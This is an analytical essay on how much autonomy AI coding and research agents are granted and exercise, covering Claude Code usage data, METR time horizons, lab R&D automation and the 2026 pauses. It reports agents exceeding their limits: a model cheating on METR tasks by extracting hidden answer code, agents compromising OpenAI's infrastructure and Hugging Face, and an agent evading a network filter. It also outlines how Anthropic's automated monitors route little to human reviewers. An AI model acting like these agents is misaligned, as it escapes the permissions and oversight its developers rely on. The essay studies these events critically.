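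The best reply is that the autonomy scales already describe a relationship between a person and a system. Each step on the SAE scale up to level 4 moves a specific job from a person to the car, and Feng and colleagues explicitly define their levels as roles for a user. Timaite and Castelle partly concede this when they say that some autonomy levels are relational, though they reject the idea of full autonomy as a property that a system could attain. A state that licenses cars to carry passengers without a driver also has to specify which driving it permits, on which roads, and who takes over when the car fails, and it can use the SAE scale to do so. The scale doesn't settle who should be liable after a crash, but a court can use it to establish who was supposed to be watching the road.

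Dung gives a reason to doubt that agency is a matter of attribution. He sets aside research on when people ascribe agency to machines because superficial features, such as physical appearance, strongly affect their judgements. If agency were only a matter of attribution, it would be hard to explain how anyone could be mistaken in treating a chatbot as an agent. Timaite and Castelle could fairly reply that holding someone accountable is a settled social practice and more than a first impression, but a society can also hold the wrong things accountable.

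None of this justifies the top levels of the agency scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's highest level of goal complexity is for a system that can generate its own goals without limit, one step above a system that manages many subgoals. Chiappetta and Mahari's scale of purpose, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce, runs from purely reactive behaviour to "endogenous, self-directed agency" at level 4. The last step on both scales adds goals that originate with the system, which people who deny that AI systems are agents say these systems lack. Numbering that step as the next level gives no reason to think that a system would reach it by gaining more of the same abilities.

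## Claude Code and the growth of autonomy in use

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. A programmer types a request, such as fixing a failing test, and the model reads files, edits them and runs commands until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. By default it needs approval for each action, but users can switch on full auto-approval. This setting largely determines its granted autonomy. How long it works without human intervention is one measure of its exercised autonomy.

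Anthropic has published figures on both, so Claude Code is a good case for testing the common prediction that people will leave AI systems to do more and more alone. The prediction rests on four premises:

- Abler models can work for longer before they need a person.
- Approving every step costs more as the number of steps grows.
- People come to trust a system that has worked for them before.
- Competition rewards whoever delegates more.

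Each could be true while the others are false. A hospital might never let a model run overnight, however capable it became, and a firm under pressure from rivals might delegate work to a model that can't do it well.

### Early versions of the argument

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that even very advanced AI could remain a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. Any program that works out the best action could likewise show it to a person instead of carrying it out.

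In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern replied that this arrangement would be unstable. People who ask for directions want to reach their destination, so a car that drives them there is worth more to them than a good map. Gwern also expected agents to be more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from and how long to compute before answering. An agent can limit itself to giving answers, so in principle the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool.

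That last step shows only that an agent could hold back whenever acting would do harm, if it has learned when to. It doesn't show that the agent will hold back, which is what someone deciding whether to switch off approvals needs to know.

The short post *Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. When someone asks a tool for the best plan their resources allow, the tool itself is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act.

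Chan and colleagues set out the incentives more fully in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. One of their four characteristics of agentic systems, affecting the world without a human in between, is close to autonomy in the everyday engineering sense. They argued that a system that needs less human intervention is cheaper to run. It may also find better methods than its designers would have specified, as AlphaGo did when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that confused onlookers. Armies may fear rivals whose systems don't wait for human decisions, and researchers gain prestige from building such systems. They also cited a lack of regulation, though the European Union now has its AI Act and Singapore has a framework for agents.

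Neither work treats the outcome as inevitable. Gwern allowed that regulation or fear of rare disasters might slow or even stop adoption, though the pressure would remain. Chan and colleagues pointed out that people can campaign to ban some uses of these systems while working to make them less harmful. The argument therefore predicts pressure towards autonomy, and only records of use can show how much autonomy people actually give these systems.

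### How Anthropic measured autonomy in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish. It also drew on a sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build products on its models. Anthropic has no reliable way to link those calls into sessions, so it judged each one separately.

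For Claude Code, the basic unit was the turn, which runs from when the model starts work until it stops for any reason. Only one turn in a thousand lasts longer than the 99.9th percentile.

| Measure | What Anthropic compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Longest turns (99.9th percentile) | October 2025 and January 2026 | Rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 |
| Median turn | The same months | Stayed near 45 seconds |
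| Sessions on full auto-approval | Users with fewer than 50 sessions and users with 750 | About 20%, against over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | Users with about 10 sessions and more experienced users | 5%, against about 9% |
| Tool calls with some human involvement (public API) | The simplest tasks and highly complex ones | 87%, against 67% |
| Questions from the model | The simplest tasks and the most complex | More than twice as frequent on the most complex |

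Only the turn-length figures measure change over time. The rest compare more and less experienced users, or harder and easier tasks, so they can't show by themselves that autonomy is growing.

All the data come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and benefits when customers delegate more to it. Software work dominates Claude Code and makes up nearly half the API calls. Anthropic also used Claude to classify how complex each task was and whether a person was involved. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so the figures of 87% and 67% are upper limits on human involvement. Turn lengths don't have this problem because Anthropic measured them directly.

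The Claude Code figures also leave out runs with nobody at the keyboard, which may well be the most autonomous. Anthropic's June 2026 follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, also covers only interactive sessions and describes the use it leaves out as a substantial share of activity. Outside studies don't necessarily cover much more. For example, Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* links turn length to activity on the code-hosting site GitHub, but its turns come from Claude Code too.

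### How long models can work alone

Suppose a coding task takes 200 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the task with probability $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. At 99.9% per step, the probability is about 82%. Real agents can notice and repair some of their errors, so they should do better. Still, a small gain in per-step reliability can greatly reduce how much attention a task needs.

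METR tracks this kind of improvement with its time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on software tasks, then had models attempt the same tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model made about eight attempts at each task. METR then fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the human time $t$, which one can write as

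$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \log_2 t)}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to each model. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR also reports an 80% horizon. From the formula, the two are

$$h_{50} = 2^{a/b}, \qquad h_{80} = 2^{(a - \ln 4)/b}$$

The 80% horizon is shorter because a model succeeds more often on shorter tasks.

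In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR later estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a press account citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. It gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would mean roughly a tenfold increase each year.

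The newest figures are less reliable than the one for Opus 4.5. The updated suite includes much longer tasks, and at least some of their human completion times are estimates. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result also depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

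A time horizon measures a model's capability rather than the autonomy it exercises in practice, because nobody interrupts the model during the test and its actions have no consequences outside the test. The horizon is based on how long tasks would take a person, so a model with a five-hour horizon might finish a five-hour task in twenty minutes.

Long horizons on software tasks also don't carry over to every kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes some of the open-ended tasks that METR added. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has improved models most in coding and mathematics, where a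 computer can check the answer, and it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

The research firm SemiAnalysis found a similar weakness in November 2026, when it tested agents on realistic work in 11 fields with a limit of eight hours per task. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that the best agent, built on Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks. In law, every model scored zero. Safety filters lowered the scores of some leading models, and the companies that wrote the tasks sell training data to AI developers, so they may have had reason to make the tasks difficult. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that a lawyer could leave current agents to work alone for long.

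It is less clear whether people leave more capable models alone for longer. The longest turns in Claude Code grew about 1.8-fold in roughly three months, close to the 1.7-fold growth expected if their length doubled every four months. But the median turn did not get longer, and neither did turns at almost any other percentile below the 99th. Anthropic suggests that an influx of cautious beginners kept the typical turn short. Most requests may also be small, so a more capable model would not need to work on them for longer.

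The longest turns got shorter after mid-January. Anthropic's two explanations are that its user base doubled between January and mid-February, and that people returning from holiday may have replaced hobby projects with narrower work tasks. If the second is right, hobby projects may also have inflated the January peak. There is good evidence that more capable models can be left alone for longer on software that a computer can check, but the evidence that people do this comes from about one turn in a thousand.

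### The deployment overhang

Anthropic claims there is a significant "deployment overhang", meaning models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If so, autonomy could keep growing for some time even if models stopped improving.

The longest Claude Code turns lengthened smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. This is Anthropic's best evidence that model capability was not the only cause, because if it were, each release should have produced a jump. Anthropic infers that people were also learning to trust the product and giving it more ambitious work, and that the product itself was improving.

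That inference is reasonable, but the data are weak evidence for it. Anthropic plotted a seven-day rolling average, which would soften any jump, and users may take time to change how they work with a new model. Latent Space, a newsletter about AI engineering, read the chart differently. It saw a dip when the user base doubled, then a rebound with the release of Claude Opus 4.6, which would suggest that new models do matter.

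Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These figures don't show whether the tool could have managed with even less help.

Anthropic also compares METR's figure of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with its own 99.9th-percentile turn, given here as about 42 minutes. It warns that the two aren't directly comparable, but concludes that together they suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle. However, METR's figure is in human working time, while Anthropic's is in elapsed time. If the model works about seven times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn contains about five hours of human work, and the two figures match.

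The comparison also depends on how often the user needs the agent to succeed. METR's five-hour figure is the task length at which Claude Opus 4.5 fails half the time, and few people would leave important work to a system that unreliable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam looked at real tasks that staff at Google and OpenAI had given their agents. The agents succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. On METR's benchmark in early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on four-hour tasks.

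Naam's numbers also have problems. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster, which would explain part of the gap. But the real tasks are closer than a benchmark to what a Claude Code user faces. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents were completing 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Someone who accepts a 50% success rate would see unused capacity in these figures, while someone who needs 80% might conclude that people already delegate too much.

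So the two measures do not establish an overhang. A better test would keep the model fixed, randomly give some users more latitude and compare the quality of the finished work. An overhang is still plausible for routine coding, because even users with 750 sessions probably approve some commands manually in more than half their sessions, and many of those commands must be safe.

### The cost of approving each step

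If an agent needs 200 approvals for one job and a person takes 15 seconds to give each one, the approvals take 50 minutes. If the agent works for 10 seconds on each of the 200 steps, its work takes about 33 minutes. The whole job then takes about 83 minutes, and 60% of that time goes to approvals.

Gwern explains why this matters with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process. If a person accounts for a share $h$ of the total time, then however fast the machine becomes, the whole process can speed up by at most

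$$S_{\max} = \frac{1}{h}$$

In the example, the limit is about 1.7. Doubling the agent's speed would save 17 minutes, while removing the approvals would save 50. As the agent gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the total time, and the case for removing the approvals grows stronger.

Most Claude Code sessions are much smaller than this. The June study found that each prompt set off around 10 actions on average, and that a typical session had about four turns. That makes about 40 actions, which would take 10 minutes to approve at the same rate. Some prompts set off more than 100 actions, though, and approving those would take more than 25 minutes per prompt.

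The API figures are consistent with people overseeing AI less when oversight takes more effort. Claude found some human involvement in a smaller share of calls on complex tasks than on simple ones. Anthropic suggests that this may be because step-by-step approval becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, or because experienced users bring harder tasks and also grant more latitude. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Calls on complex tasks still showed some human involvement 67% of the time, so the effort required had not led people to stop overseeing the work altogether.

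Running several agents at once makes their work even harder to review. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports that by mid-October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at the same time, and that total agent time had grown from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. A person supervising four agents can't read every command, even if no single agent runs for long. Turn length doesn't measure growth in the number of agents running in parallel.

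Approval is still worth the trouble when mistakes cost enough. If checking $n$ steps at $t$ minutes each lowers the chance of failure by $\Delta p$, and a failure costs $c$ minutes to put right, then checking pays when

$$\Delta p \cdot c > n t$$

Suppose the 50 minutes of approvals lower the chance of failure from 30% to 10%. The approvals are then worthwhile only if a failure would be worse than losing 250 minutes. A failure would be far less serious than that for a code change that a programmer can undo in seconds, but could easily be worse for a command to a chemical plant, which Zheng and colleagues count as irreversible.

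Anthropic classed only 0.8% of API calls as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This helps explain why people could stop checking many of the others without much risk. It also means that the effort of approving actions gives users the most reason to grant autonomy where errors do little harm. Users can reduce that effort by requiring approval only for the few commands that could do lasting damage.

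### Trust, interruptions and questions

Anthropic interprets the rise in auto-approval with experience as growing trust, but notes that new users start with a default setting that requires approval, so some of the rise may come from people changing a setting they never liked. The comparison also favours satisfied customers, because people who had bad early experiences, such as the agent ruining their files, probably stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions.

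Experienced users also interrupt more often, even though they seem to trust the agent more. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how they supervise it. Beginners approve each action beforehand and so rarely stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. Harder tasks may also account for some of the interruptions. People interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%.

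Interruptions show that people are still watching, but they don't replace approvals one for one. A user who approves ten actions in a turn can stop any of them before it happens, while a user on auto-approval who interrupts 9% of turns steps in about once in eleven turns, often after the agent has acted. Feng and colleagues worried that people asked to approve everything would stop paying attention, and Anthropic's figures can't show whether a user who never interrupts is paying attention either.

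The June study suggests that a user's expertise matters as well as how long they have used the tool. Claude rated each user's expertise at the task. Each prompt led to about five actions for novices and about 12 for experts. Some difference remained when Anthropic compared similar kinds of work, task value and occupation. Experts also succeeded more often. By Anthropic's strictest measure, which required evidence such as passing tests, novices succeeded in 15% of sessions, while users at intermediate level or above succeeded in 28% to 33%. People who give the agent more to do may therefore be better at describing the work and spotting mistakes, which is a sounder reason to delegate than familiarity with the tool.

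Even so, the people in these sessions made, on average, about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

The model limits its own autonomy too. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and the gap widens as tasks get harder. Of the times it stopped itself, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 11% were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic cautions that the model may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so how often it asks is partly a design decision. If a later model asked fewer questions, its exercised autonomy would rise even if no user changed a setting.

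Trust can also be misplaced. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. SemiAnalysis found that models broke at least one rule in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials. A user who checks only whether the program runs could miss both problems and become more confident after each session. The usage data support the idea that people delegate more as they gain experience, but they don't show that this confidence is justified.

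### Competition and its limits

Gwern's most direct example of competition is high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, removing the overseer can double the speed, and a firm that keeps its overseer will lose trades to a firm that doesn't. But when something breaks at a firm that has removed people, the losses can mount faster than anyone can work out the problem.

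Gwern also describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves that the computer suggested. By around 2007, players were increasingly winning because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. After that, people mainly contributed by preparing openings. Because human involvement had become a source of errors, removing it gave a competitive advantage.

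Much commercial work lacks the clear result that ends a chess game, and a bad contract may do no visible harm for years. Anthropic found that no field outside software accounted for more than a few percent of its API calls. It suggests that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance because checking the work takes so much effort. Firms in those fields also compete, so competition alone evidently doesn't lead them to delegate work to AI.

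Delegation is also not always cheap, although Chan and colleagues expected it to be. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices. That was 62% more than in September, which suggests the company thought it was worth the money. But a small firm might hire a person instead.

Chan and colleagues considered the objection that failures would discourage companies from deploying more autonomous systems. They called this barrier "unfortunately weak" compared with the hype and investment favoring deployment, and noted that companies had repeatedly deployed systems that failed and then deployed more. Anthropic's usage data can't test their claim because they don't show whether users who delegated less lost business to those who delegated more. AI laboratories are a harder test because they compete intensely and make the agents themselves, yet in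 2026 some of them paused work on their most capable models after agents went beyond the limits set for them.

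## AI research in the laboratories, where autonomy was extended and then restricted

Anthropic and OpenAI use their own agents to help build their next models. In September 2026 both companies published figures showing that the agents' share of this work had risen quickly since the start of the year. Both companies also restricted some of their agents that summer, after a series of hacking incidents. The laboratories therefore give the clearest evidence on whether autonomy can go down as well as up.

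### How Anthropic rates Claude's share of the work

On 17 September, Anthropic released its R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI, a research institute, wanted to track the automation of AI research task by task. Economists usually take their task lists from O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs, but its entry for computer researchers is too vague for this, so Epoch AI wrote its own list of more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5.

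Some of those tasks involve monitoring training runs. The table applies the scale to a hypothetical run that stalls overnight, using Anthropic's labels for the levels.

| Level | Role of the AI | How the stalled run gets going again |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | An engineer finds the fault and repairs it |
| AL1 | Marginal | The engineer asks the AI what an error message means |
| AL2 | Assists | The engineer leads the search, and the AI speeds up parts of it |
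| AL3 | Collaborates | The AI does large parts of the repair under close direction, and the engineer makes the decisions |
| AL4 | Leads | The engineer asks for a working run, then supervises, corrects and approves what the AI does |
| AL5 | Autonomous | The AI notices the fault and repairs it with little or no human involvement |

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August (AL4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, so at least 64% must have been at AL3. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

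At AL4, where the AI "leads", a person still sets the task and approves the result, much like the approver at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. The 26% therefore measures how much autonomy Claude exercises under supervision. If Anthropic told its staff to direct Claude more closely, the figure would fall even though Claude had not changed.

The ratings are also imprecise. Epoch AI calls its own "quite subjective". Anthropic notes in the post introducing its index that its own models produced the ratings. Those models worked from Slack messages and other internal records, which may not show how often a researcher had to step in. If Anthropic rated both months in the same way, a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is probably too large to be an artefact, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

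At this scale, much of the supervision is automatic too. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor checks every action before it happens, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A separate system goes through the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. Individual researchers may follow their own agents closely, but the company's central monitoring shows people very little of what the agents do.

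### OpenAI's automated research intern

On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that handles well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set priorities, choose which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a model.

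OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of research work, using Epoch AI's list. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, the agents were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output.

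The agents also needed a good deal of help. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that the agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. This is consistent with the claim about the intern, whose definition includes human direction, but it shows how much the claim depends on that direction. The statistic leaves out failed tasks, and an intervention could be anything from a one-line correction to a rescue. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and excluded uncertain cases.

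### What outside researchers found

Claims like these are hard to check from outside. In July OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that the release's 81-page safety document does not mention this. They devised a test called a shadow evaluation, in which they give an agent the central question of a strong unpublished paper and ask the researchers who wrote it to grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

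Kirgis and colleagues did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One concerned personas and the other TabPFN, a model for data in tables. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments and full web access. They did all the engineering without human help. The reviewers scored the two results 2 and 1 out of 6 and considered both clear rejections.

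Most of the failures came from poor judgement. The agents proposed directions close to those the original researchers had taken, but tested them on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, then presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance, but they mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with hours to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent.

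A supervisor would probably have caught several of these mistakes on the first day. At AL4, unlike in this test, a person can send the agent back to try something else. The agents also don't show this weakness when someone else has set the target. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can rerun the code behind a published paper and get the same results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

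Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the result is good evidence about agents in mid-2026 and weaker evidence about those in use now.

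METR researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to unreleased results and to staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), their main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty.

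Very little of this came from agents working alone. Anthropic's researchers mainly used AI as an assistant, although METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Even if the estimate were right, it would not mean that the company moved 12 times as fast. If AI speeds up a share $p$ of the work by a factor $s$ and leaves the rest alone, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of

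$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

With $s = 12$ and $p = 0.55$, $S$ is only about 2. Checking is one part of the work that has not kept up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code.

METR acknowledges a serious weakness in its report. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material and took out most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. His full reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). By his account, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model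 on its own, which fits what Kirgis and colleagues found.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI began restricting its agents on 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI says it shut down the service that ran its training environments and later restored it with significant new restrictions. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 7 August, after early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, it confined work on Astra to more secure environments.

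In the same period, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, according to its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

By then OpenAI was easing its restrictions. It restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved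 GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

AI systems had exercised more autonomy than they were granted, and the companies responded by granting less. It is less clear how long the companies will keep these restrictions. OpenAI said it would resume the training it paused in September only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Meanwhile, its researchers kept using agents, and used them more heavily in October than in September. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's training runs for two unreleased models finished in August–September and September–October. The summer restrictions and the chief executive's September call for a slower pace therefore did not stop the company from training new models.

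OpenAI also reported that in the week after it restricted Astra, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. Restricting one model moved most of the work to others, whose agents may have been less capable but were still running.

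The pauses therefore look more like interruptions than reversals, at least in the amount of work that agents do. Some permissions did become narrower, since OpenAI restored its training environments with tighter limits. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to a real reversal, because OpenAI had planned to offer the model to the public. But a company that shelves one model for exceeding its limits can still release a later one that stays within them.

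### The case against full autonomy

Some researchers think developers should never build fully autonomous AI agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argued this in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) while working at Hugging Face, more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into the company.

Mitchell and colleagues divide AI systems into five levels according to how much of a program's behaviour the model controls. Software for booking trips can illustrate all five. At the lowest level, the model writes an itinerary and the program prints it. At the second, the model chooses between branches that a developer has written, such as one for trains and one for flights. At the third, it chooses which search tool to call and what to enter. At the fourth, a multi-step agent also decides whether to continue, so it can search, compare and search again until it has booked the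 trip. At the top level, the model writes and runs new code, and Mitchell and colleagues list the system alone as in control.

To connect these levels to risk, they collected claims about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and sorted them under 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and trust. For each value, they considered what happens as the level rises. Some risks come from the underlying model and are present at every level. An inaccurate model gives a wrong answer at the bottom of the scale, picks the wrong tool in the middle, and makes errors that compound when it runs for many steps. Other risks depend directly on the access people grant. An agent connected to a bank account to shop for its owner could also empty the account.

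Mitchell and colleagues' best argument for drawing the line at the top level is about security. At the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code can create breaches that no developer foresaw, and it can keep creating processes outside the scope of the safeguards people built. As a warning, Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1980 false alarm in which American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people discovered the error only by checking one warning system against another.

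The agent that got past OpenAI's network filter in September is a good example of what they feared. Their paper contains no measurements, though, and its ratings of risk and benefit are their own judgements. It supports the claim that handing over control creates new ways for things to go wrong, but it doesn't establish how often they will or whether the damage outweighs the benefits.

Mitchell and colleagues also doubt that "agency" is the right word for what these systems have. They note that AI agents are not known to have the beliefs and desires that accounts such as Davidson's require, so they prefer to write about autonomy. They conclude that no philosophical case for the benefits of agency offsets the risks. Their main argument doesn't depend on this doubt about agency, because a program that empties a bank account does the same harm whether or not it has goals. Someone who thinks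 language models have goals could therefore accept the whole case against full autonomy.

### Replies to Mitchell and colleagues

The most obvious objection to banning fully autonomous agents is that a ban would forgo their benefits. Mitchell and colleagues report "no clear benefit" from such agents, but by their own analysis agents become more helpful, and accurate ones more efficient, as their autonomy increases. They would have to explain why the gains stop just before full autonomy. One of their examples of a beneficial machine is a bomb-disposal robot. If such a robot loses radio contact inside a damaged building, it has to act alone or stop, and people could die if it stops. OpenAI argues more broadly that automated researchers could help to solve alignment and build defences against dangerous agents. OpenAI sells the technology, and this benefit is still only a hope, but a complete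 ban would remove the chance of achieving it.

Mitchell and colleagues answer that people can have most of these benefits from semi-autonomous systems and should always keep some control. Their answer assumes that people use the control they keep. A reviewer who approves everything provides little protection. At Anthropic, people already see only a tiny share of what the monitors flag.

The word "fully" causes more trouble because it is defined in two ways. In the text, a fully autonomous agent can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". In the scale of levels, it only has to create and run new code. By the second definition, Claude Code is fully autonomous even when its user approves every command, and so are most of the AutoGen applications that Cihon and colleagues scored. By the first, those applications might not qualify if they ran inside a sealed container. A stricter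 definition, requiring that people have given up all control, may not fit any existing system. Even the agents that broke into Hugging Face depended on computers that OpenAI could switch off.

A workable rule would have to name the controls that people must keep. Mitchell and colleagues suggest some, including reliable ways to override an agent and methods for verifying that it can't get around its constraints. Such a rule seems better than one based on whether an agent writes code, because an agent that writes code all day could comply with it, while a much simpler agent that nobody can stop would break it.

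Anthropic argues that a laboratory that paused alone would only change who leads. It proposes a system for several laboratories in several countries to slow down or pause together, with a way for others to verify it, The Next Web reports. The argument is convenient for a company that wants to carry on in the meantime, and it doesn't make growing autonomy inevitable. OpenAI paused work on its best models twice in a year of intense competition, so a company can choose to grant less autonomy at least for some weeks, though competition could make that choice hard to sustain if its rivals don't do the same.

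### What could hold autonomy down

Incidents have had the fastest effect so far. They led OpenAI to shut down a training service in July, and no law or standing commitment led to anything comparable in 2026. But the effect fades once the company has fixed that fault, which is why the summer's largest run resumed within six weeks.

Poor reliability limits autonomy more steadily. A laboratory gains little from leaving an agent alone for six days if the agent abandons its best ideas in the first ten hours. The companies are working harder to remove this limit than any other. OpenAI reports that its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July across tasks of several lengths. If agents learn to judge when a line of research has failed, the main practical reason for keeping a researcher involved will weaken, but the safety reasons will remain.

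Liability could limit autonomy without anyone deciding in advance how much is too much. A laboratory that had to pay for every system its agents broke into would have a reason to restrict them before the next incident. Liability works best when the victim can trace the damage and put a price on it. It is poorly suited to a risk such as losing control of AI development, because the harm might be beyond repair by the time anyone could sue.

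Voluntary commitments are easier to obtain and to abandon. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company, and NDTV Profit described it as legally unenforceable. These provisions concern how a company checks itself, and none limits what an agent may do alone.

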